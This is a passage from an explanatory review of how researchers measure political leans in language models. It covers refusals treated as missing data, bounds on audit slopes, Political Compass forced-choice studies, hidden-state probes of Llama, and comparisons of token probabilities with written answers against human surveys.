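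Even a stable preference may not match what the model would write. To check this, a researcher needs questions that the model refuses in some wordings and answers in others. They can then test whether the odds from a refused wording predict the position the model takes in an answered one. If 70% of the positions it takes are "agree", always predicting "agree" would be right 70% of the time, so the odds have to do better than that. The close match that Jaipersaud and Creager found isn't evidence here, because they placed the chosen letter in the conversation before the model acted.

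This test can't cover questions that a model always refuses. In the audit, all 900 of Gemma 4 31B's answers about abortion were refusals, so there was no position to predict.

### Refusals as missing data

Survey researchers often treat refusals as missing data. If refusing is unrelated to the answer a person would have given, the people who answer still represent everyone, but if people with one opinion refuse more often, the results are biased. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the recorded answers alone, but they can use those answers to limit how large the error could be.

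Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and agrees with 70% of the other 60, which makes 42 agreements. If it would have disagreed on all 40 refused questions, its full agreement would be 42%. If it would have agreed on all of them, it would be 82%. With a refusal rate r and an agreement rate a among the answers, the range is

a(1 − r) ≤ full agreement ≤ a(1 − r) + r

The width of the range equals the refusal rate, so asking more questions doesn't narrow it. The 70% figure is correct only if the model would have agreed just as often on the questions it refused. Counting each refusal as half an agreement, which is also an assumption, gives 62%.

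In this example, even the direction is uncertain, because the range includes 50%. With 70% agreement among the answers, the whole range lies above 50% only if the refusal rate is below about 29%. If a model refuses more than half the questions, the range always includes 50%, however it answers the rest.

Option probabilities could help to fill the gap if they passed the tests above. Suppose they favour agreement on 30 of the 40 refused questions, and that the favoured answer matches the model's position 80% of the time. The expected number of agreements among the refused questions is then

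30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 26

That would put full agreement at about 68%. If the favoured answer were right only half the time, the estimate would be 62% whichever answer the probabilities favoured.

All of these calculations assume that there is an answer behind each refusal, as there is when someone who voted won't tell a pollster who they voted for. A chat model may have no answer until a prompt forces one. In that case, the refusal is itself a result, and there is no missing answer to estimate.

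### Worst-case bounds in an audit of six systems

The September 2026 audit reports refusal as a separate result and tests how much refusals could change its other findings. It assigned users one of five identities on abortion, from strongly conservative (−2) to strongly liberal (+2). Its main measure is a slope, the change in the answer's score for each step along this scale. A positive slope means the answers move toward the user's side.

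In the extreme-bounds test, the audit assigns each refused answer whichever score, 0 or 10, weakens the slope most. The opposite scores give the upper bound.

| System | Refused | Slope, answers only | Slope, refusals scored 5 | Extreme bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 |
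| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | 0 | −3.00 to 3.00 |

Gemma's bounds are the easiest to reproduce, because it never took a position. The lower bound gives all its answers to the two conservative identities a 10 and all its answers to the two liberal identities a 0. With equal numbers of answers for each identity, the slope is

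[(−2) × 10 + (−1) × 10 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0] / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = −3

Reversing the scores gives +3. These are the steepest slopes that the two scales allow, so Gemma's answers rule out nothing.

Only GPT-5.5's bounds are entirely above zero. The other systems that took positions also tended to follow the user, but their refused answers could in principle have reversed the pattern. On Catalan independence, the result holds for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which refused only 35% of the time on that topic.

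Scoring refusals at the midpoint avoids the wide bounds, but it can hide an effect or create one. DeepSeek's slope on abortion falls from 1.53 to 0.36 under this rule. On climate change, Gemma mostly refused users who were sceptical of the science, and scoring those refusals at 5 raises its slope from 0.20 to 0.69.

The audit also uses a less demanding test, which the economist David Lee published in 2009. It assumes that switching the user from liberal to conservative may turn some of a system's refusals into answers, or some of its answers into refusals, but not both. The researcher discards answers from the group that received more of them until both groups have the same response rate, once by removing the highest scores and once by removing the lowest. If a system answers 35% of one group and 5% of the other, this removes 86% of the first group's answers. The slopes pass this test for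 every system that took positions, except Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence, where those systems answered some users far more often than others.

Both tests measure how a model's answers change with the user's identity. A researcher could adapt them to measure a lean by instead comparing answers across statements with different political directions.

### Estimating refusal and lean in two stages

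Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, estimated refusal and lean separately using item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test takers and questions on a common scale. They studied two older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and trained a liberal and a conservative version of each for comparison. Each model responded 105 times to each of 105 statements about US politics. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement and a separate category, "prefer not to answer".

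The first stage estimates how likely a model is to avoid statement i:

P(avoids i) = exp(α_i(θ − β_i)) / [1 + exp(α_i(θ − β_i))]

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid statements, β_i is the value of θ at which it avoids statement i half the time, and α_i is how sharply avoidance rises around that point. (The paper has a minus sign in the denominator, evidently by mistake, since the result could then exceed 1.) The statement that best separated avoidant from non-avoidant models was that the government should put opportunities for economic growth before economic equality.

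The second stage uses only the replies that took a position. It gives each model a second score, from liberal to conservative, and allows the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" to vary by statement.

ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and Llama 55.02%, while the partisan versions did so 0.42% to 12.56% of the time. In the replies that took a position, each original model scored between its liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested.

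The avoidance rates show that a forced choice would have turned nearly all of ChatGPT's replies into positions it didn't otherwise take. But the conclusion about bias is stronger than the evidence supports. ChatGPT refused more than 90% of the time, so its liberal–conservative score is based on about 820 of its 11,025 replies, and the missing answers could favour either side. ChatGPT could also lean considerably and still score between two deliberately partisan versions. Wachter and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study.

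Their design could also help test the option probabilities. A researcher could calculate option shares for all 105 statements and check whether the shares predict the positions a model takes on the statements it answers. If they did, the shares for the statements it avoids would be more credible, though still unconfirmed for any statement it never answers.

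## Does a balanced answer conceal a lean?

A balanced answer can conceal a lean, but it doesn't have to. The same hedge can come from a model with an unstated preference, from one that is nearly indifferent, or from one that has learned to give balanced answers to contested questions and has no single preference. In the last case, the side the model picks when forced to choose depends on the wording, the language or the user.

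The table illustrates each case with invented log-odds of supporting a higher retirement age, calculated from answer-token probabilities. Each figure is averaged over both option orders and a reversed statement.

| State of the model | Plain question | Reworded question | Question in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference held back | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Near indifference | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Norm of balance, no single preference | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

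The option mass would be low in every row, so the three states differ only in the average and spread of their readings. A model holding back a preference gives similar readings throughout, with an average well away from zero. An indifferent model and a model that has only a norm of balance both average about zero, but the indifferent model's readings are close together and the other model's are far apart.

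A single forced choice can't distinguish these states. With the plain question, the model with a held-back preference and the model with only a norm both give −1.2, or about a 77% probability of "disagree". The indifferent model could also reach −1.2 on a single wording, with no correction for format, if the format shifted it 1.1 toward "disagree". All three would then answer "disagree" at temperature zero.

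Real readings would be harder to sort because a nearly indifferent model might look strongly committed, as GPT-4o did with the marbles. A researcher would need a separate measure of the lean's strength, such as the numerical ratings Huang collected. A model may also be in a different state on each issue.

### Early tests with the Political Compass

In August 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* responded to a paper that had reported ChatGPT agreeing with Democrats most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor put the paper's 62 statements to ChatGPT as ordinary questions. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 and answered 5 directly, while GPT-3.5 refused 33 and answered 24. On the rest, the models said they had no personal opinions but gave a view anyway. Many of the refusals were hedges, since they included replies that described different viewpoints. When the models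 had to pick a multiple-choice option, both answered directly about 80% of the time.

The paper that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised reported no refusals. It tested an older model, text-davinci-003, and asked for the answers as a list with a fixed separator. They guess that OpenAI trained its models to follow such formats closely because other software often has to read the output. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that the format also affected the direction of the answers, which mostly agreed with Republicans once he reversed the order in which the prompt asked about the average Democrat and the average Republican.

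In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested more systematically how forcing models to choose an option affects their answers. They found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass had done this. They then gave ten models the test's 62 statements with the four answer options but no instruction to pick one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave valid answers for 75.8% of the statements.

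The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for only one, and 6 refused to answer. So a disclaimer about having no opinions doesn't guarantee a balanced text. A reader could see which side those 22 replies favored without looking at any probabilities.

Pressing harder for an answer affected models differently. The GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included such threats. Small changes in wording also changed the models' choices. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

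In a last experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in these texts with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the opposite direction.

The models changed only from agreement to disagreement when they wrote open answers instead of choosing from options, which suggests that one or both formats pushed them toward agreeing or disagreeing. If open writing had only revealed a preference that the options hid, some changes in the other direction would be likely too. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, but this may partly reflect which statements they had agreed with when given options. The open prompts also demanded a stance, so the experiment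 compares two kinds of forced answer and doesn't show what preference, if any, lies behind a hedge when the model is free to give one.

Röttger and colleagues place the models between a single stable character and a collection of many possible ones. On some statements, the models kept the same position in every wording, as we would expect if they were holding back a preference. On others, the answers looked more like draws from a range of opinions. They argue that the side a model picks only when forced does not justify conclusions about the model.

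*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced test on narrower grounds, as a consistent way to compare many models, and limits its claims to positions on the Political Compass. This use requires only that researchers treat all the models alike, not that any model has a lean.

### Offering a neutral option

A researcher can keep the multiple-choice format and add neutral options. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of stated and revealed preferences, offered 24 models "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alongside the two substantive answers. (It is unrelated to the paper of the same name on spaces before answer letters.) When asked for their preferences, the models chose a neutral option 48.2% to 100% of the time. *Mind the Gap* concludes that forced comparisons often impose a decisive preference on models that may not have one.

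Roughly, an indifferent model should choose "Equal Preference" and a model whose answer varies with the circumstances should choose "Depends". Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends". But a model trained to avoid taking sides could choose either label while still favouring one side, and response-form bias can also affect which label it chooses.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social stereotypes, has evidence that forced answers aren't arbitrary. It added "Skip" to yes/no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons. Models used these options, but when they answered, their preferences closely matched those from the forced version. This doesn't establish that these preferences came from the content of the questions, because a bias toward "yes" or toward option "A" would also remain after another option was added.

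### A partisan direction inside Llama

Tam compared hidden states in the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. To find a partisan direction, Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a classifier on the chat model's hidden states to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. It worked best at layer 18 of 32, where a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The score is

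s = h · ω

Here h is the hidden state, ω is the list of weights the classifier learned, and positive values are on the Republican side. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Most were about politics, history or science, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and some were about everyday subjects, such as how to cook a steak.

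| Version | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Chat model | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The base model's scores covered a range more than four times as wide as the chat model's. Its text varied too. It continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's own voice, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural. The chat model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. According to Tam, the chat model wrote neutral text covering several perspectives on all 84 prompts.

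The base model's examples are partisan, but they don't all lean the same way. It produced text calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and supporting diversity programmes in the federal government, but also text calling public health insurance for everyone a disaster. A few examples can't rule out an overall tendency, but these are consistent with a model that can continue a text in whichever partisan voice seems likely. Alignment training may therefore have suppressed a range of voices rather than one preference.

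### Why a positive score was not a political stance

Nearly all the chat model's scores were positive, which puts them on the Republican side of the classifier's boundary. To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a constant plus a small number of features. This one was trained on the same tweets and had 32,768 possible features, of which 64 were active at a time. The average score then splits into three parts:

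0.169 ≈ 0.114 (constant) + 0.041 (features) + 0.013 (error)

The constant makes up 68% of the score. It is the same for every prompt, so it can't represent a view on abortion or any other particular issue. Tam attributes the constant to where congressional tweets fall on the partisan direction.

That explanation doesn't quite fit the other figures. If Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, the average of all the tweets must lie between those values, but the constant is 0.114. A constant learned in training doesn't have to equal the average exactly, and the two calculations may have differed. The constant's origin is therefore less certain than Tam suggests, though it still isn't an answer to any question.

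The features contribute much less because they nearly cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 of them push the score toward the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it back by 0.191. Most of the difference comes from one feature, which is active on tweets with numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Tam gives the party split for 20 of its top tweets, and 18 were Republican. The chat model also writes formal, structured replies, and this style makes it score as slightly Republican.

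Tam also identified five features tied to recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. Some were active in the base model, but all five were exactly zero on every prompt in the chat model.

To test whether such features affect the text, Tam added them to the hidden states of both models during generation. The partisan scores moved by the same amount in both. The base model's text also changed, with diversity programmes described as "a joke" under one feature and a moral imperative under another, but the chat model's text remained balanced. Tam claims from this contrast that training cut the causal path to the output.

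The partisan direction in the model's hidden states can still affect what it writes. In earlier work on the same chat model, Tam shifted the hidden states along the whole direction during writing and got partisan text, sometimes for the opposite side from the one intended. The model can therefore write partisan text as well as neutral text, but this doesn't establish a hidden preference, because Tam caused the shift.

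### Whether forced choice creates the left lean

Many studies have found that chat models lean left, while Tam found balanced text and slightly positive scores. Tam suggests that the left lean may be an artefact of the forced-choice format. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" can't set out arguments on both sides. Its default answers may then happen to match the progressive ones on a particular set of questions, even if it has no general preference for progressive policies.

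The suggestion is plausible, but Tam's experiments don't test it. They used only unfinished sentences, so they don't compare forced and free answers from the same model, and they didn't measure answer-token probabilities. If Llama's odds between "agree" and "disagree" favoured progressive answers whatever the order of the options, and still did when the statements were reversed, that would count as a lean even if the model never expressed it unprompted.

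The comparison between the base and chat models is also limited because Tam learned the partisan direction from the chat model alone. Tam warns that the base model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan positions, and a direction learned from the base model might give different results. The study covers only one small model from 2024, and other developers' training may work differently.

If a left lean came only from a test's choice of questions, different questions should sometimes give a different result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, by Joel Barmettler, compared models' answers to the 2023 version of Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, with their votes on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Barmettler gave the models the official summary of each referendum and told them to vote yes or no. Eight leading models,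 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave enough answers on both for a comparison.

On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, and the further right a party was, the less they agreed with it (an average correlation of −0.77). On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in the centre or centre-right. On average, the models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to the Centre party on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums (a correlation of −0.25, not distinguishable from zero).

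Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large mostly voted no, supporting only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, respectively. Neither was choosing a political side. Grok, for example, rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was progressive and 94% of those where a yes was conservative. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change, though a preference for the word "no" would give the same result.

These results are evidence against a general left lean that would appear on any political test. They are weaker evidence about leans on particular issues, because the questionnaire and the referendums asked about different proposals. A model could support a minimum wage and oppose a particular farming law in every equivalent wording, and its overall position would still differ between the two tests. The answer scale also changed from four points to two, which lowers agreement, though Barmettler argues that it can't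 reverse the order of the parties. The models may also have seen some referendum results in training. Barmettler found that they matched the outcomes of votes held after their release about as often, with no significant drop, but there were few such votes.

Neither test allowed the models to give a balanced answer, so the study compares two forced formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Barmettler left out of the comparison, refused 98% of the German referendum questions when given the short summary but only 13% when given the full official text. Its answers to the full text can't show what it would have chosen from the summary.

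### How reasoning changed neutral and refused answers

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models about 20 subjects, from abortion to sport, with "Neutral" and "Refused" as separate answer options. Each model answered every question five times, first directly and then with an instruction to write out its reasoning. The researchers scored answers from −1 to +1, with opposite positions at the two ends. Their non-neutrality index is the average distance from zero, counting a refusal as zero. It ranges from 0 for a model that always refuses or chooses "Neutral" to 1 for a model that always takes an extreme position.

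| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Reasoning made some models less neutral and others more neutral. Refusals account for at least part of the change in the GPT models, which refused more than the other models when answering directly but much less often when they reasoned.

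The index can make a model that usually refuses look moderate. In one set of results on abortion, GPT-4 Turbo took a position in only 9% of its answers, and those answers averaged −1.00, the strongest support for abortion rights on the scale. With refusals counted as zero, its index for the subject would be about 0.09. That value is low because the model mostly refuses, even though it is one-sided when it answers, and a model with no strong view could score the same.

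Reasoning might create the position a model ends with rather than uncover a preference behind its refusal. When the researchers asked models to reconsider their answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed from "extremely concerned" to "not at all concerned" about AI systems using personal data. It had first answered from a human point of view and then decided that a machine has no such concerns. The answer depended on the role the model took, which fits a model without a single preference better than one that conceals a preference.

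Kour and colleagues also distinguish subjects on which the models were consistently neutral, such as religion, from those on which they took strong but conflicting positions, such as free speech. Both patterns can produce an average near zero, so the researchers also calculated the standard deviation of a model's scores across the questions on each subject. A researcher could apply the same measure to answer-token log-odds.

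When asked directly which of two broad perspectives they aligned with, the models described themselves as more neutral than their answers to the detailed questions suggested. This could reflect a withheld preference, or a norm of balance that applies most strongly when a question is openly about political identity. The example answers in the prompts may also have affected the results, because chat models sometimes copy examples and one of these favoured slightly higher taxes on people with high incomes.

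### Measuring the balanced text itself

Researchers can measure whether a hedging model's text favours one side without forcing the model to choose. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate replies on 20 contested issues. The prompts came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five models replied as they usually would, and GPT-5.4 also wrote replies arguing for each side and balanced replies with one paragraph for each side.

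Participants stated their own position on the issue and then rated how much they approved of the reply. The researchers converted these ratings to a 0–1 scale. The table gives average approval among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue. The gaps may differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
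| GPT-5.4, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, usual reply | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual reply | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual reply | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, told to balance | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

Liberals approved of GPT-5.4's usual replies more than conservatives did, but the gap almost vanished when the model had to give balanced replies. If GPT-5.4 does lean liberal, a balanced format can keep nearly all of that lean out of the text, as judged by readers. However, not all of the usual replies in this study were hedges, and approval is only an indirect measure of political direction. People may dislike a reply because it is vague or because it gives the other side any space. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced reply than for a reply that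 took their side.

Grok has the same average gap as the balanced replies, but for a different reason. Its usual replies pleased liberals more on issues such as abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on issues such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. These differences largely cancelled out in the average. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political stance in generated text, describes the same problem, in which an average lean of 0.00 can mean either that every reply was balanced or that one-sided replies offset each other. Reporting the share of balanced replies next to the average would distinguish these cases.

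Another approach is to map which positions a model will argue for. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, asked models for essays on the 62 Political Compass statements, first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each essay from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with refusals handled separately. Its ratings matched the researchers' in direction on 90.3% of the 248 essays that both researchers also judged. The abstract lists 28 models, but the method section and results table cover 27.

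The researchers plotted each model's positions and calculated the share of the political space those positions enclosed. The share ranged from below 1% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would write strongly left-liberal essays but not authoritarian or right-liberal ones, even when the role called for them.

Two models with nearly the same default position can have very different ranges. Without a role, GPT-4 and DeepSeek V2 both scored within one point of the centre on each axis, which runs from −10 to +10. With roles, GPT-4's essays covered 45.1% of the space, while DeepSeek V2's stayed near the centre whatever the role and covered only 5.6%.

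A model can argue for a position it wouldn't choose, so a wide range doesn't show that it has no preference. In the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, OpenAI's model was usually balanced by default but argued either side on request. A narrow range doesn't show that a model is concealing a preference, because the model may have learned to stay balanced in every role or may be poor at following the role instructions.

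## Which signal better reflects a model's lean?

Written answers have the better record so far, but mainly on questions that the models were willing to answer. In comparisons with human surveys, they usually matched the survey data better than token probabilities did. They were also steadier, except in the smallest models. For questions that a model refuses or hedges, no test appears to have shown that either signal reflects a lean. The choice between them also depends on what a researcher means by "better".

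### What "better" could mean

| Standard | What the researcher compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what users read | The signal and a sample of ordinary replies | Positions that appear only when the situation changes |
| Stability | The signal under several equivalent questions | A steady format bias or a steady refusal |
| Agreement with independent measures | The signal and, for example, the model's numerical ratings | Errors that both measures share |
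| Prediction of conduct | The signal and what the model does in another task | Leans that this task gives no chance to show |

The written answer meets the first standard almost by definition, because it is what users read. Answer-token probabilities could also meet it if they predicted the positions taken in a large sample of replies, but they may not, given mismatch rates of 13% to 66% in the Llama 2 family.

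Stability limits how well a signal can do in any comparison with another measure. In psychological testing, reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reappears when someone measures the same thing again in an equivalent way. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

A low correlation between a set of ratings and a probability reading from a single form may mean only that the reading is noisy. Suppose the reading has a reliability of 0.3 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.9. Even if both reflect exactly the same lean, their expected correlation is only √(0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.52. Averaging the reading over eight equivalent forms with independent errors would raise its reliability to about 0.77 and the expected correlation to about 0.83.

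A high correlation can also be misleading. A model's ratings and written answers may agree only because it has learned to stay near the middle of any scale. That habit is less likely to explain the model's behavior in a different kind of task, so predicting that behavior is stronger evidence that a signal reflects the model's lean.

### The case for each signal, and for neither

One argument for using the written answer is that it is all the user sees. If every reply to a question about the retirement age is balanced, the odds between "Yes" and "No" don't influence any reader. The text can also show things that those odds can't, such as a condition ("if life expectancy keeps rising") or a one-sided choice of arguments. Anyone can read the text and check the researcher's classification.

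But the text can't distinguish between two models that always hedge. Both might hedge on all 100 questions, even though their log-odds, averaged over balanced forms, are −1.2 for one and 0 for the other. If that difference persists, it could matter once something removes the hedge, such as a new system prompt or a user who insists on an answer. The argument for using probabilities is that they show this graded disposition in advance. Researchers can test this by removing the hedge and checking whether the first model sides against a higher retirement age more often than the second.

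Both arguments assume that the model has a lean. If it instead has only a range of possible views, and the prompt determines which one it expresses, then the answer-letter probabilities and the position taken in an essay are responses to different prompts, and neither is closer to the model's real view. The reversals that Röttger and colleagues found between multiple-choice answers and opinion pieces are consistent with this explanation.

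Models do seem to have a stable lean on some questions. Huang collected numerical ratings of moral dilemmas in different forms, each in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't match its earlier ratings by looking back at them. Between 79% and 97% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between dilemmas rather than between forms. This suggests that these models had fairly settled stances on these dilemmas, but they may not have a settled stance on another issue, such as the retirement age. Researchers therefore have to check for a stable lean on each issue before they can ask which signal reflects it.

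### What direct probability measurements show about language

Jaipersaud and Creager cite Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) as a precedent for reading preferences from answer tokens. The paper's experiments support a narrower claim than its title, which suggests a general argument for using probabilities over prompted answers.

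Hu and Levy compared two ways to find out what a model knows about English. In the direct method, they give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". In the other method, they ask the model a question about the sentence, such as which word is most likely to come next, and read the probabilities after the question. They call this question a metalinguistic prompt because it requires a judgment about language.

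| Task | Direct method | Metalinguistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | Probability of the actual last word | Probability of the same word after a question about what comes next |
| Pick the plausible word | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same two words after a question that names both |
| Judge a single sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Yes" against "No" when asked if a sentence is good English |
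| Compare two sentences | The same two sentence probabilities | "1" against "2" when asked which sentence is better |

The first task used 606 sentences, the second used 395 pairs, and the last two shared 735 pairs. Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, and three OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less as the task and prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

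Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about a sentence doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant knowledge. They describe this gap between knowledge and answers using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker produces in a particular situation. For a language model, they associate competence with the probabilities of whole strings of text and performance with responses to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that no such gap exists, because a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence.

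The argument that a hedge conceals a lean needs a similar gap, but Hu and Levy's results don't support the usual first-token readout. They scored the metalinguistic prompts from token probabilities too, comparing "Yes" with "No", or "1" with "2", after a question. That method did worse in their study, and comparing "A" with "B" after a political statement is the same kind of measurement.

The political equivalent of the winning method would compare the probabilities a model assigns to two opposing statements, such as "The government should raise the retirement age" and "The government should not raise the retirement age". This works for grammar because the probabilities reflect which sentences people write, which is the knowledge being tested. For opinions, the probabilities might only reflect which statement is more common in the training data. A model could assign a high probability to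 a slogan and still argue against it in every reply.

None of the six models was a chat model, although several had further training on instructions. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them, and they suggest repeating the experiments on chat models. They also say prompting is still useful for open-ended answers and for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities.

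### Comparisons with human survey data

Two studies from 2025 made a related comparison with newer models on moral or political topics. Both scored each method's accuracy against human survey answers.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how people in different countries judge behaviour such as divorce, abortion and tax evasion. It scored the models against the average answers in two surveys, the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and a 2013 Pew survey (8 topics in 39 countries).

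For the probability score, they compared the log-probabilities of opposite endings, as in "In Germany, divorce is morally good" and "In Germany, divorce is morally bad". They did this for five pairs of opposites in two sentence templates and combined the results. For the direct rating, they told the model to recall the country's norms, reason step by step, and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five such scores.

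The direct rating matched the surveys better for all 20 models. The table shows the correlation with the survey averages for three of them.

| Model | World Values Survey: probability | World Values Survey: rating | Pew: probability | Pew: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

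On average, the rating raised the correlation by 0.098 on the World Values Survey and by 0.168 on Pew. The choice of method can also change how models rank. On Pew, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked 19th of 20 by probability score and 4th by rating.

Part of this advantage may come from the reasoning, since only the rating followed a written analysis. The probability scores also varied in quality. Where a provider didn't return token probabilities, the researchers generated 20 one-token samples and estimated the probability of a word as

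(number of times it appeared + 1) / (20 + 2)

A word that never appeared gets 1/22, or about 4.5%. If neither ending appeared, both get the same value and the comparison shows no preference, even if one was a hundred times as probable as the other. Ratings have a weakness that matters more for refusals, which is that the software recorded a zero when it couldn't find a number in a reply. A refusal would therefore look like a neutral judgment. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

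Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested answer tokens more directly in *Survey Response Generation*. They gave a model details about a real survey participant, such as age and party identification, and had it predict that person's answer. The study covers eight ways of getting the prediction, ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, and 32 million simulated responses. Three of the four surveys ask how people voted, and the other asks Americans about social and cultural change.

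The table compares five of the methods. The first three number columns show how much each method's F1 score differs from the first-token readout's. This score runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common answers equally. Differences in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last column shows how well a method's answers agreed when the researchers reversed the options or replaced letters with full text (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

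| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement across formats, 32B–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First token, only listed answers allowed | +0.082 | (+0.066) | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| Reading after "My answer is" | (+0.013) | (+0.059) | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted written choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | (+0.015) | 0.74 |
| Open text, then classified | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |

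Open text did better than the first-token readout on every survey, and its answers changed much less when the format changed. Adding an answer prefix, a common remedy when the answer options receive little probability, helped little. Ahnert and colleagues advise against the methods based on token probabilities. These methods scored poorly partly because they more often gave no valid answer, which counted as an error.

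In the restricted written choice, the model fills in a short structured record instead of writing free text, and the software lets it write only one of the listed answers. The choice therefore still depends on token probabilities, and the model can't refuse. This method's advantage over the first-token methods must come from where and in what format the model answers. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that such a record resembles the tasks in the models' further training.

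The first-token readout sometimes did better than open text. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it had the highest agreement across formats, at 0.34, compared with 0.20 for open text. It also came closer than open text to how groups of Americans split their votes in 2016, perhaps because it gives a probability for each answer instead of a single choice. But researchers can also get graded answers without access to token probabilities, by having the model write a percentage for each option. This method did about as well as the first-token readout on the 2016 vote and clearly better on the other three surveys.

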